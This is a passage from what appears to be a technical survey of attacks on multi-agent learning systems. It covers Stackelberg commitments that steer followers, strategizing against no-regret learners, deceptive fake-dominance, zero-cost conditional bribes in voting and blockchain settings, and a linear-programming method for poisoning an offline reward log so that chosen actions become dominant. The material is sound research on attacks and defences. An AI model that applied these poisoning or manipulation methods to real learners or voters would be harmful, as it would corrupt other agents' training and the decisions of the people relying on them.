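An attacker who already has a target doesn't need to check every possible one. In a game with one state, it can solve a single linear program to find whether any commitment makes the target an equilibrium and, if so, which one costs least. (With several states the problem can be NP-hard even for one learner.) The hard part is making sure the followers don't settle on a different equilibrium. To eliminate a rival equilibrium, the attacker has to give at least one follower a reason to leave it, and it can choose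 which follower and which alternative action. The number of combinations multiplies with each additional rival.

The proof for two followers who don't randomise uses a game in which each follower picks one of $r$ actions or a fallback. If both pick action $i$, each earns the probability with which the leader plays $i$. The fallback gives follower 1 a small fixed payoff $c$, so matching on $i$ is an equilibrium exactly when the leader plays $i$ with probability at least $c$. By adjusting its probabilities, the leader can produce any non-empty set of these $r$ equilibria. There are $2^r-1$ such sets, which is more than a billion for 30 actions. Coniglio and colleagues then set the leader's payoffs so that its best commitment reveals the largest group of points in a network in which no two are linked. Finding that group is the independent set problem, which is NP-hard.

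When followers can randomise, the forecast is hard even if the leader has no decision to make. Basilico and colleagues start from a known construction that turns any logical formula into a two-player game. The game always has a poor equilibrium, in which both players choose their last action. It has other equilibria, which are much better for both, only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Basilico and colleagues add a leader who has a single action and receives a tiny payoff if the followers choose their last actions. Even a rough estimate of the leader's payoff in the best equilibrium would then show whether the formula can be satisfied. With 20 actions per follower, that payoff is about a million times larger if the formula can be satisfied than if it can't.

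In both proofs, the followers share an interest in some outcomes. They earn the same amount for matching in the first game, and both prefer the better equilibria in the second. They can't share such an interest if their game is zero-sum once the leader has committed. Each follower then has the same expected payoff in every equilibrium, and a linear program can find an equilibrium. The leader's payoff may still vary between equilibria, but if one is strict, it is the only equilibrium. Conflict between the followers therefore makes the forecast easier, although it doesn't necessarily reduce the resources the attack needs.

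### What an attacker can still do

An attacker only has to solve the particular game it faces, not the worst case. Basilico and colleagues ran general-purpose optimisation software on randomly generated games, with a limit of one hour per game. With two followers, the software found the exact optimum in some games with as many as nine actions per player. With 40 actions per player (64,000 joint outcomes), it still found plans whose payoff was within 35% of a proven upper limit. A faster method that only improves a plan locally did much worse, typically achieving 10% to 20% of the optimum even in games with at most seven actions.

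Adding followers sharply slowed the exact method. The table gives average times under the optimistic assumption. In a polymatrix game, each pair of players plays its own two-player game, and each player's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the games it plays.

| Followers | General game, 4 actions each | Polymatrix game, 5 actions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 3 | 143 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
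| 4 | 2,017 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| 5 | 2,213 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

The one-hour limit probably lowers the average times for the largest general games. Times also grow for polymatrix games, reaching 1,170 seconds for five followers with six actions each.

For the pessimistic case, Basilico and colleagues had only a trial-and-error search with no guarantee. In the small random games where they could check its results, the leader's worst-case payoff was close to its best-case payoff. If that holds more widely, an attacker in a typical game may lose little by being cautious. But random payoffs are a poor guide to games with several stable conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, and equilibrium selection matters most in those games.

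### Followers who ignore one another

In some groups, learners are affected by the attacker's behaviour but not by each other's. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (De Nittis, Marchesi and Gatti, 2018) gives the example of a guard who patrols an airport, a bank and a church while two gangs decide which to rob. The first gang values the airport most and the second the bank. Neither gang's payoff depends on what the other does, so each responds only to the patrol and there is no equilibrium between them to predict.

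For a fixed number of followers, the leader can solve such games in polynomial time under either assumption, but it has to try every combination of responses. With three buildings, two gangs make nine combinations and ten gangs make 59,049. De Nittis and colleagues prove that the problem becomes hard when the number of followers can grow, even if the guard's payoffs are the same against every gang. The guard has only one patrol, and a change that steers one gang may make another respond in a way that hurts the guard. Approximation is more promising here than for followers who interact, because a simple method guarantees a polynomial approximation factor.

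These games are mathematically equivalent to games with a single follower whose preferences the leader doesn't know. So an attacker facing one learner that could be any of ten types has to do the same computation as an attacker facing ten separate learners.

Polymatrix structure helps much less when the followers need not be separate. The hardness result for two followers who can randomise holds even in polymatrix games. De Nittis and colleagues show that even when followers don't randomise, the pessimistic problem has no useful approximation for some fixed number of followers.

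### Followers who learn over time

So far the leader has committed once and the followers have responded perfectly. Real learners adjust gradually, so the leader can also change its behaviour as they learn. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much a leader can gain this way against one no-regret learner.

They first show that the leader loses almost nothing by committing. Under mild conditions, it can adjust its best commitment slightly so that the desired response beats every other by a positive margin, and a no-regret learner then rarely plays anything else. This is the paper's most useful result for an attacker with a target action. If some fixed behaviour makes the target the learner's best response by a positive margin, the attacker can find it with a linear program and keep to it.

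Changing behaviour over time can earn more. In the following game, adapted from theirs, each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

No fixed commitment earns the leader more than 0. The leader wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but if the leader plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Mid.

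Suppose instead that the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500, against a learner that always chooses the action with the best total so far. After the first half, Left has a total of 50, Right has 0 and Mid has −500. After the switch, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds, while Mid gains 1 per round and takes all 500 rounds to catch up with Right. So the learner plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the leader earns about 900. The original game replaces 0.1 with a quantity that shrinks as the number of rounds grows, so the leader's average approaches 1 per round.

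The learner ends this sequence with a total of 0. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have given it 0, and always playing Left would have given it −450, so it has no regret. However, it would have gained 450 by playing Mid in every round where it played Right. A learner that also avoids this kind of mistake has no swap regret, and Deng and colleagues prove that no leader can get more than the value of the best commitment against such a learner. The same limit holds for any no-regret learner if the learner has only two actions or the two players' payoffs always add up to a constant.

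Deng and colleagues described the best sequence as the solution to a control problem but left open how hard it is to compute. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, gave a first negative answer by proving that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best total in time polynomial in both the size of the problem and the precision required. The result is weak because the proof only separates a total of $T$ from a total of $T-1$ over $T$ rounds, a difference that hardly matters to an attacker. The proof also assumes a learner that always picks the action with the best past total, a rule that doesn't guarantee low regret.

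*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) gives the stronger result. The learner uses multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret method that plays action $b$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta\,r(b)}$, where $r(b)$ is the total that $b$ would have earned so far and $\eta$ sets how fast the learner reacts. Unless P equals NP, there is a constant $c>0$ such that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the leader a total within $cT$ of the best sequence, so the shortfall per round doesn't shrink as the game gets longer. The proof encodes a version of the travelling salesman problem, with each leader action standing for a route between two cities.

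*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, October 2026) extended the result to a wider class of learners, namely those that rarely play an action whose total past payoff is well behind another's. The problem remains hard even if the leader may randomise in every round and only has to compete with the best sequence of non-random actions. The problem is easy if the leader and the learner have directly opposed interests, because the leader can play its best response to the learner's current behaviour in each round, and the learner's regret limits how much more any other plan could gain.

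All these results concern a single learner, but they also hold for several, because adding a learner whose payoffs never vary changes nothing. Both of the stronger theorems let the number of actions grow with the number of rounds, so they don't rule out efficient planning in a small game with many rounds. Efficient methods already exist for games with two actions per player, for learners with a short memory, and for some auctions and contracts. The difficulty is in getting the last constant share of the reward, which an attacker who only wants its target played may not need.

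The leader can solve the selection problem from the two-follower example when the followers learn. Suppose both followers favour whichever action has done best so far. The leader can start by playing X, which makes A dominant for follower 1 and B dominant for follower 2. Once they have settled on (A, B), the leader switches to Y. Each follower still earns 2 and would get 0 by deviating alone, so both stay, and the leader earns 10 per round from then on. The pessimistic limit of 7.5 applied only because the leader had to commit once and for all.

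### Making the forecast easier

An attacker can also look for situations where the followers' behaviour is easier to compute, such as correlated play. If a mediator privately recommends an action to each follower, and no follower gains by ignoring its recommendation, the recommendations form a correlated equilibrium. The conditions are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so a leader can find its best commitment together with the recommendations in polynomial time. Basilico and colleagues use correlated equilibria to speed up the search when the followers have no mediator. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the best correlated payoff is an upper limit on what the leader can get, and their algorithm skips any leader action whose limit is too low. For a leader that doesn't randomise, this raised the largest general games they could solve from 13 actions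 per player to 20.

Few attackers will have a mediator whom their victims obey, but part of this method works without one if the victims are no-regret learners. The average play of such learners approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, whose conditions are also linear. For any fixed behaviour of its own, the attacker can therefore compute the best and worst long-run averages with two linear programs. The programs grow with the number of joint actions, which exceeds a billion for 30 learners with two actions each.

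If the followers move in a fixed order, a follower who sees what the others have done doesn't have to guess. This removes much of the ambiguity about which equilibrium the followers will play, but Basilico and colleagues cite a proof that the leader's problem is still NP-hard when followers move one at a time.

Dominance is more promising, and *Inception* makes unusual use of it by having the attacker fake it. In the game at the start of this section, the attacker pretends that it prefers R whatever the victim does. The victim believes this and plays U. The attacker then plays L and earns 5, twice what it could get from an honest commitment.

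Finding the best lie of any kind is complicated. It becomes manageable if the attacker considers only fake payoffs that make one of its own actions dominant, because a victim who thinks the attacker is rational will then expect that action. The attacker tries each of its actions as the decoy, works out the victim's best responses, and chooses its own best reply to the response that is worst for it. In a Markov game, it repeats this for each state, working backwards from the last step. This procedure takes polynomial time, though a lie outside this class might do better.

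The attack works only if the victim trusts the false information. A victim who ignored it and maximised its guaranteed payoff would play U and D equally often, which would leave the attacker with a payoff of 2.5. A victim who learned from actual play would soon notice that the attacker is playing L and switch to D.

*Inception* considers only one victim. With several victims, a successful lie would settle what they expect from the attacker but not what they expect from each other. In the two-follower game, if the leader claimed to prefer Y, both (A, B) and (B, A) would remain equilibria. If it claimed to prefer X, (A, B) would become dominant, and the leader could then play Y and collect 10. The lie therefore has to create dominant strategies for the victims as well as for the attacker.

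## Promised payments that never fall due

The leader in the previous section could steer its followers only through its own play, and they might still settle on an equilibrium it didn't want. An attacker with money can avoid this problem by announcing, before anyone plays, what it will pay each player for each joint action. It sets the payments so that each player's part in the target joint action is a dominant strategy.

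Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, studied an outsider of this kind, which may be a benefactor or a saboteur. It can only promise payments of zero or more, and can't change the rules, forbid an action or fine anyone. It must be able to observe what the players do, and the players must trust it to pay.

In the paper's opening example, two agents each choose between a fast machine and a slow one. If both choose the same machine, each earns half of what it would have earned using that machine alone.

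| | Agent 2 uses fast | Agent 2 uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses fast | 3, 3 (agent 1 is promised 10 more) | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 uses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 (agent 2 is promised 10 more) |

Without the promises, the agents are in equilibrium whenever they use different machines, but neither knows which machine the other will choose. With the promises, if agent 2 uses the fast machine, agent 1 earns 13 by also using it and 4 by using the slow one. If agent 2 uses the slow machine, agent 1 earns 6 from the fast machine and 2 from the slow one. The fast machine is therefore dominant for agent 1, and the slow machine is likewise dominant for agent 2. The agents use different machines, and the outsider owes nothing, because both promises apply only if the agents choose the same one.

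### The price of a target

A promise costs the attacker money only if the joint action it covers occurs. Monderer and Tennenholtz call a set of promises a $k$-implementation if it leads the players to the target and the attacker pays at most $k$ there. They assume only that players avoid dominated actions, where one action dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better.

Let $z$ be the target, $U_i$ player $i$'s original payoff and $V_i$ the payment promised to it. The attacker has no reason to reward an action outside the target, since that would only make the action more attractive. So it rewards player $i$ for playing $z_i$, by enough to match the best alternative against every combination $x_{-i}$ of the others' actions:

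$$V_i(z_i,x_{-i})\ \ge\ \max_{x_i}\big[U_i(x_i,x_{-i})-U_i(z_i,x_{-i})\big].$$

If every player follows the target, the attacker pays only the amounts promised for $x_{-i}=z_{-i}$. For any other combination it can promise more than the minimum at no cost, and this makes $z_i$ strictly better somewhere, as dominance requires. The price of the target is therefore

$$k(z)=\sum_i \max_{x_i}\big[U_i(x_i,z_{-i})-U_i(z_i,z_{-i})\big].$$

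Each term is the amount that one player would gain by being the only one to deviate from the target. The price is zero exactly when every term is zero, meaning that no player gains this way and the target is a pure Nash equilibrium.

In the first example in this report, making B dominant for both learners with a margin of 1 required payoff changes of 12 units. An attacker who promises the same amounts pays only the 4 units that apply when both learners play B. The other 8 units are never paid because they apply only when one learner plays A, and neither will. Making B dominant therefore costs the attacker no more than making it a strict equilibrium for both learners to play B.

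Adding players doesn't make an equilibrium more expensive either. With ten players, the attacker can promise each one a large sum for keeping to the target whenever another player deviates. This rule covers every combination of the others' actions. But if one player deviates anyway, the attacker owes the other nine the promised sum, so the total it must be able to cover grows with the number of players.

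The formula gives the price of a single target outcome. Finding the cheapest promises is harder if the attacker would accept any of several outcomes. Monderer and Tennenholtz tried to prove that this problem is NP-hard, but later researchers found an error in their proof. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in *Game Implementation*, proved that it is NP-hard even with two players and a budget of zero. For each action the attacker wants to eliminate, it has to choose an acceptable action to dominate it, and the possible combinations multiply. The problem is also hard in larger groups where each player has two actions and a payoff that depends on only three other players.

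An attacker can also bring about a random equilibrium for free by acting as a mediator. It privately recommends an action to each agent and promises a large sum to anyone who obeys when someone else doesn't. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that this makes obeying a dominant strategy for any mixed or correlated equilibrium, and if everyone obeys, the attacker pays nothing. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the attacker must pay 2 to bring about any fixed outcome but nothing for the random equilibrium.

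### When the players' goals conflict

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, so the price of mutual defection is 0. If both cooperate, a player who switches alone rises from 3 to 5, so the price of mutual cooperation is 2 + 2 = 4. A benefactor can promise each player 2 for cooperating. Cooperating then earns 5 against a cooperator, the same as defecting, and 2 against a defector, where defecting earns 1. Both players cooperate, and the benefactor pays a total of 4.

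An outsider who wants the harmful outcome doesn't have to pay or promise anything, because each player already does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

In *Manipulation in Games*, Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues show that an outsider can also push players into a worse outcome than their conflict alone would produce. In their example, two suspected bank robbers can each stay silent, testify against the other or confess. Each robber's payoff is the number of years saved from a four-year sentence.

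| | Silent | Testify | Confess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Testify | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Confess | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the police promise nothing, both suspects testify and serve three years each. The police then promise a suspect who confesses a benefit worth five years if the other stays silent, and two years if the other testifies. Confessing is now the best choice if the other suspect stays silent or testifies, and no worse than any other choice if the other confesses. Both confess and serve the full four years each. Neither promise applies, so the police have added two years in total without having to give either benefit.

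Free control of this kind can be fragile. Once both suspects confess, neither loses anything by switching, so a learner that needs a positive margin might not keep confessing. A margin of 0.1 would cost the police 0.2. In the machine-sharing example, however, each agent loses at least 1 by deviating alone, so the attacker gets a margin of 1 for free.

### Voters who want the same result

Players whose goals don't conflict can be just as cheap to control. In Dal Bó (2004), *Bribing Voters*, a property developer wants to buy a green area from three neighbours, who decide by majority vote. Each would lose $L$ if the sale went through, so all three want to reject it. The developer offers each neighbour a tiny sum $\varepsilon$ for voting yes, plus $L$ if that vote is pivotal, meaning the proposal would have failed without it.

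| The other two votes | Payoff for voting no | Payoff for voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | $\varepsilon$ |
| One yes, one no | 0 | $-L+L+\varepsilon=\varepsilon$ |
| Both yes | $-L$ | $-L+\varepsilon$ |

Voting yes is better by $\varepsilon$ in every row, so all three neighbours vote yes. The proposal would still pass if any one of them voted no, so no vote is pivotal and the developer pays only $3\varepsilon$. If a single neighbour owned the land, the developer would have to pay at least $L$. The attack in this example becomes cheaper as agents are added, and the same scheme works for larger committees under any voting rule that doesn't require unanimity.

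This follows from the price formula. Three yes votes are already an equilibrium without bribes, because one neighbour switching to no would not change the result. Nobody would expect that equilibrium, though, since voting no is never worse than voting yes and is sometimes better. The bribe makes yes the better choice when a vote is pivotal. The developer never has to pay it, because no single vote is pivotal when there are three yes votes.

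In the published version of *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2007) identifies the ability to reward decisive votes differently as a key condition. The working paper calculates how much the price rises when that condition or another assumption changes.

| Situation with three voters | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| Majority rule, with extra payment for pivotal votes | 0 |
| Majority rule, with the same payment for every yes vote | $2L$ |
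| Majority rule, with payment only if the proposal passes | $2L$ |
| Majority rule, with pivotal bribes and a personal cost $c$ of voting yes | The smaller of $3c$ and $2(L+c)$ |
| Unanimity rule | $3L$ |

Without pivotal bribes, the developer has to compensate a bare majority in full, so the price grows with the size of the committee. A secret ballot prevents pivotal bribes because the developer can't see who voted which way. The cost $c$ could be a guilty conscience or, for a legislator, a lower chance of re-election. A voter bears it even when the vote changes nothing, so the developer has to pay for it.

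### Voters who earn a reward for agreeing

Some blockchain systems pay users to report facts about the outside world. Users vote on whether a statement is true (1) or false (0), and everyone who sides with the majority receives a reward $P$. If each user expects the others to tell the truth, telling the truth is the best response. Buterin (2015) describes an attack on these systems in *The P + epsilon Attack* and credits it to Andrew Miller.

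Suppose the statement is false. The attacker promises to pay $P+\varepsilon$ to everyone who votes 1, but only if the majority votes 0.

| | You vote 0 | You vote 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The majority votes 0 | $P$ | $P+\varepsilon$ |
| The majority votes 1 | 0 | $P$ |

Voting 1 now pays more in both rows. Everyone votes 1, so the false answer wins and the attacker pays nothing. This result is also more stable than the one in Dal Bó's example, because a lone user who votes 0 loses the whole reward $P$.

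Buterin applies the same reasoning to Bitcoin, whose miners choose which version of the transaction record to extend. At the time, a miner earned 25 bitcoins for a block, but only if the version containing it won. An attacker could promise 25.01 bitcoins to anyone who mined on the attacker's version, payable only if that version lost. Joining the attack would then be the better choice whichever version won. Buterin notes that Bitcoin has survived despite this flaw, and suggests that some miners may be altruistic enough to make attackers doubt that an attack would succeed.

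The table leaves out the case where one vote decides the result. *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* (DanielVarga, 2015) describes a version with 99 voters who each earn 10 for siding with the majority and lose 1 if the attack succeeds. The attacker promises 11 to each voter who supports the attack, payable only if it fails. The commenter Woett pointed out that supporting the attack is not strictly dominant, because when the other 98 voters are evenly split, a voter earns 10 by opposing it and 9 by supporting it. A split of 50 against and 49 in favour is therefore an equilibrium, and it would cost the attacker 539.

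Buterin replied that such a finely balanced split is unrealistic in a large group, where some people are confused or act irrationally. The attacker could also add a pivotal bribe like Dal Bó's, promising slightly more than 1 extra to each supporter whose vote decides the result. Supporting the attack is then best even when the other voters are evenly split. When all 99 voters support it, no single vote is decisive, so the attacker still pays nothing.

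### Conflict and failure to coordinate

The neighbours all want to reject the sale, and no neighbour gains from another's loss. The voters on the blockchain all want to match the majority. Neither group starts with the conflicting goals of a prisoner's dilemma, but an attacker can control both votes at almost no cost because the members can't commit to act together. Dal Bó observes that pivotal bribes turn the vote into a prisoner's dilemma. Each neighbour can then earn a little more by voting in a way that hurts the others.

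The price formula contains only what each player would gain by deviating alone, so it doesn't measure how far the players' interests conflict. In an invented example, the target and learner 1's payoffs stay fixed, while learner 2 receives either the same payoffs as learner 1 or their negatives. Learner 1 gets 1 at the target and 2 if it deviates alone.

| Learner 1's payoff if learner 2 deviates alone | Price if the learners share payoffs | Price if their payoffs are opposed |
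|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

In the first row, learner 2's deviation hurts learner 1. Learner 2 would gain 1 by deviating if the two were opponents but would not deviate if they shared payoffs, so conflict raises the price. In the second row, the deviation helps learner 1, so learner 2 would gain from it only if they shared payoffs, and conflict lowers the price. The 2023 conjecture that an attacker could exploit conflicting goals to reduce its costs therefore holds for some targets but not others, at least when the attacker pays only for the outcome that occurs.

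### Objections and replies

A promise works only if the players believe it. Buterin suggests that an attacker could make its promise credible through its reputation, a trusted third party who holds the money, or a smart contract (a blockchain program that pays out automatically). Dal Bó notes that a company that lobbies one legislature after another has a reason to keep its word. *Game Manipulators* (2023) studies outsiders who use conditional offers to extract fees from players, and it also requires that nobody can withdraw an offer once it is made.

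If the target costs nothing to achieve and everyone follows it, the players never find out whether the attacker could have paid. Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues, in *Mechanism Design by Creditability*, consider a bankrupt outsider and show how it can check efficiently whether a target is achievable at no cost. But an attacker that has to prove it can pay needs real capital. Buterin describes a defence that exploits this, in which voters put down large deposits and those in the minority lose more the closer the vote is. The attack still works, but the promised bribe has to exceed the deposit rather than the much smaller reward. A few failed or mistaken actions could also trigger payments the attacker never expected to make.

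Players might also coordinate against the attacker. The neighbours could agree to vote no, but each would still gain by breaking the agreement. A binding contract would work, such as one that fined anyone who voted yes. Dal Bó suggests that political parties can make such deals among legislators enforceable. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* considers a buyer who expects the bribed members to coordinate on the equilibrium they like best. The buyer can respond by bribing more members than it needs. Each member is then less likely to be decisive, and so is willing to accept a smaller bribe.

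A well-organised group could profit from the attack. In the 99-voter game, a split of 50 against and 49 in favour earns the group 1,039, compared with 990 if there were no attack and 891 if everyone supported it. Deciding who votes which way is difficult, however. Buterin argues that if everyone agrees to support the attack with a probability of 49%, each voter who gains from supporting it will want to raise that probability, and the agreement will fail.

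Repeated play gives the players another way to enforce an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each can cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. This sustains cooperation if the players value the next round at least half as much as the current one. The attacker can respond by promising a bonus to anyone who defects while the other cooperates. If the next round counts 0.9 times as much as the current one, a bonus of 17 makes it worthwhile to break the agreement. But the players could then take turns defecting, so that one of them collects the bonus every round and each averages 11 per round instead of 3. Monderer and Tennenholtz recognise that colluding players might exploit the promises this way and leave the problem open.

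No-regret learners threaten the attacker less because they don't plan such punishments and will drift towards defection. However, a promise alone doesn't influence a program that learns only from the rewards it receives, so an attacker who relies on promised payments has to make them while the program is still trying the actions they cover.

The attacker also needs to know enough about the players' payoffs. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which a player privately learns which of two games it is in, and the attacker wants action U in one and action D in the other. In the game where the attacker wants U, D is worth 7 more, so the promise for U must exceed the promise for D by at least 7. In the other game, U is worth 1 more, so the promise for D must exceed the promise for U by at least 1. The attacker sees only the action, so it must make the same promises in both games and can't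 satisfy both conditions.

Finally, the free equilibria may not include the one the attacker wants. The attacker then has to pay the sum of the players' gains from deviating, as the benefactor did in the prisoner's dilemma, or settle for a different target. Majority voting is unusually vulnerable because a large majority for either result is an equilibrium. Under a unanimity rule, approval is no longer an equilibrium, because any one neighbour can save $L$ by blocking the sale. The developer would have to pay $3L$ for three neighbours and $10L$ for ten.

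## Poisoning shared data so that the target is dominant

The outsider in Monderer and Tennenholtz's scheme pays only for the joint action that occurs. An attacker who rewrites a stored dataset, however, has to change the records in advance, including records of joint actions that the learners will never choose after training. The attacker can still aim to make each learner's part of the target dominant. Wu and colleagues showed how to compute the attack of this kind that changes the data least, and how the size of that change depends on the number of learners.

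The learners train offline. Each computes a policy from a shared log of past play and then follows it without further training. Each record in the log contains a state, the joint action that the players took there, and one reward for each learner. The attacker can replace any reward with another value between $-b$ and $b$ but can't change the states or actions. It might gain access by bribing the people who supplied the records or breaking into the computer that stores them. The attack cost is the sum of the absolute changes to all the rewards, so raising ten rewards by 0.5 each gives an attack cost of 5.

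### From the log to a linear program

In a game with one state and one period, a simple learner would estimate its payoff for each joint action by averaging the recorded rewards. After the attacker's changes, the averages $R_i^\dagger$ must satisfy

$$R_i^\dagger(\pi_i^\dagger,a_{-i})\ \ge\ R_i^\dagger(a_i,a_{-i})+\iota,$$

where $\pi_i^\dagger$ is learner $i$'s target action, $a_i$ is any other action, $a_{-i}$ is what the other learners do, and $\iota$ is the margin. The inequality must hold for every $a_i$ and every $a_{-i}$, which makes the target action dominant.

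An average reward may be inaccurate, especially when it is based on a few records, so a careful learner treats every value within $\pm\rho$ of it as plausible. The attacker therefore has to raise the bottom of the target action's interval above the top of each alternative's by a set margin. Suppose the target action averages 0.2, the alternative averages 0.5, $\rho$ is 0.1 for both, and the margin is 0.1. The bottom of the target's interval is at 0.1 and has to reach 0.7, so the target's average must rise by 0.6. Wu and colleagues call this required increase the dominance gap. If the log contains ten records of the joint action, the attacker must raise their rewards by a total of 6 to close the gap.

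When the game has several periods, an action also affects the next state, and so the rewards that follow. The attacker handles this by working backwards from the last period. For each joint action $\mathbf a$ in state $s$ and period $h$, it computes the lowest total reward that learner $i$ could plausibly expect if everyone followed the target afterwards:

$$\underline Q_{i,h}(s,\mathbf a)=\min_{R} R_{i,h}(s,\mathbf a)+\min_{P}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\underline Q_{i,h+1}\big(s',\pi_{h+1}^\dagger(s')\big).$$

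The first minimum covers the plausible rewards, and the second covers the plausible probabilities $P$ of moving to each next state $s'$. The highest plausible total, $\overline Q$, replaces both minima with maxima. The attacker then requires

$$\underline Q_{i,h}\big(s,(\pi_{i,h}^\dagger(s),a_{-i})\big)\ \ge\ \overline Q_{i,h}\big(s,(a_i,a_{-i})\big)+\iota$$

for every learner, state and period, and for all the same alternatives as before.

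One of the paper's examples shows why the backward steps are necessary. The police question two suspects, Bonnie and Clyde, after each of two crimes. A relative of Bonnie pays an insider to falsify the log of past offers so that Clyde will confess both times and Bonnie won't. After the second crime, if both suspects made the same choice the first time, the falsified log makes confessing better for Clyde by 0.01, which is exactly the margin. After the first crime, if Bonnie confesses, Clyde's immediate reward for confessing must exceed his reward for holding out by about 6. This is because holding out would lead to a state where he expects a reward of 1 the next time, while confessing would lead to one where he expects −4.82.

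All these conditions fit into a linear program. The averages are linear in the individual rewards. To measure the total change to the rewards, the program adds a variable for each reward that must be at least as large as the change in either direction, and minimises the sum of these variables. The search for the worst plausible transition probabilities is a small linear program, and a standard technique called duality turns it into linear constraints.

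The attacker imposes every inequality at once and looks for the smallest change to the rewards that satisfies them all. It doesn't have to search through different ways of eliminating each unwanted equilibrium, as a leader with several followers does.

Because the target is dominant, the attacker doesn't have to predict which equilibrium the learners will select. It only has to assume that they avoid dominated actions. Each learner can confirm from its own rewards alone that its target action is dominant. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact learning algorithm either, provided it knows how wide the learners' intervals are. Wu and colleagues prove that the attack also works on a class of methods that penalise rarely recorded actions, as long as the penalties stay within the uncertainty the attacker has allowed for. The attack could fail if the attacker underestimates the intervals or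 penalties.

The program is efficient relative to the size of the log, but the log can be very large. With ten learners, two actions each, and one record per joint action, the attacker must choose 10,240 rewards in a one-period game. With ten states and ten periods, the full program has about 12 million variables, even with only one record per joint action in each state and period.

Wu and colleagues therefore offer a faster method that solves a separate program for each learner, state and period, starting with the last period. In the ten-state example, it would solve 1,000 programs with fewer than 31,000 variables each. The attack is still valid, but it may change the rewards more than necessary, because the method never adjusts a later reward to influence an earlier decision.

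### When the attack can succeed

In a one-period game, the most forceful attack gives a learner $b$ in every record where it took its target action and $-b$ in every other record. The target's interval then begins at $b-\rho$ and the alternatives' intervals end at $-b+\rho$. The attack succeeds if the margin fits between them, which requires $\iota\le 2b-2\rho$. Uncertainty accumulates over several periods, and Wu and colleagues prove that an attack exists if

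$$\iota\ \le\ 2b-(H+1)\rho$$

for every joint action in every state and period, where $H$ is the number of periods.

The intervals shrink as the log grows. Under a standard formula for their width, the condition holds if the number of records $N$ of each joint action, in each state and period, satisfies

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{4b^2(H+1)^2\log\big(H|S||\mathcal A|/\delta\big)}{(2b-\iota)^2}.$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of joint actions, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that at least one interval is wrong. With one state, one period, $b=1$, a margin of 0.1 and $\delta=0.05$, two learners with two actions each require 20 records of each joint action, or 80 in total. Ten such learners require 44 of each, or 45,056 in total. A longer game raises the requirement per joint action faster. With ten periods, the two learners need 897 records of each joint action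 in each period.

A large log normally protects learners from error, but it makes this attack more feasible because the learners become more confident in averages that the attacker can forge. Wu and colleagues conclude in their presentation slides that poisoning a large dataset is always feasible, though the attacker has to change more records.

### What the learners see

Separate attacks on each learner can cost more than a joint one, as in the paper's two-learner game from earlier. Both learners face the same payoffs:

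| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Learner plays 2 | 2 | 0 |

The attacker wants both learners to play action 1, and wants that action to be dominant by a margin of at least 0.1. It is already dominant by more than that, so a joint attack doesn't need to change any data.

Suppose the log contains ten records. Both learners played action 1 in one record and action 2 in another. Only learner 1 played action 1 in four records, and only learner 2 did in the remaining four. An attacker who treats each learner as a single-agent problem groups the records by that learner's own action. Action 1 then has one reward of 3 and four rewards of 1, for an average of 1.4. Action 2 has four rewards of 2 and one of 0, for an average of 1.6. Action 1 seems to be worse by 0.2, so the attacker has to raise its average by 0.3 relative to action 2's. Over five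 records, this requires a total reward change of 1.5 per learner, or 3 for both.

The grouped averages are misleading because action 2 appears in the log mostly against an opponent who played 1, and both actions earn more against that opponent. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

Learners that see the joint action can also require larger changes to the data. In an invented game, if the opponent plays its own target action, a learner earns 3 from its target action and 0 from the alternative. Otherwise, it earns 0 from the target and 1 from the alternative. With one record of each joint action, the rewards grouped by the learner's own action average 1.5 for the target and 0.5 for the alternative, so an attacker who treated the learners separately would leave the data unchanged. But learners who see the joint action have a reason to abandon the target whenever they expect the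 opponent to do so. To make the target dominant, the attacker must also make it the better action when the opponent abandons its own target, which requires changing the recorded rewards by a total of 1.1 per learner.

The saving in the paper's game arises because the learners compare actions against the same opponent behaviour. Conflicting goals don't explain it, since both learners earn their highest payoff, 3, at the target. Each dominance condition also involves only one learner's rewards, so the attacker can solve a separate problem for each learner. For a given set of rewards in learner 1's records, steering learner 1 requires the same total change to those rewards whatever learner 2's rewards are.

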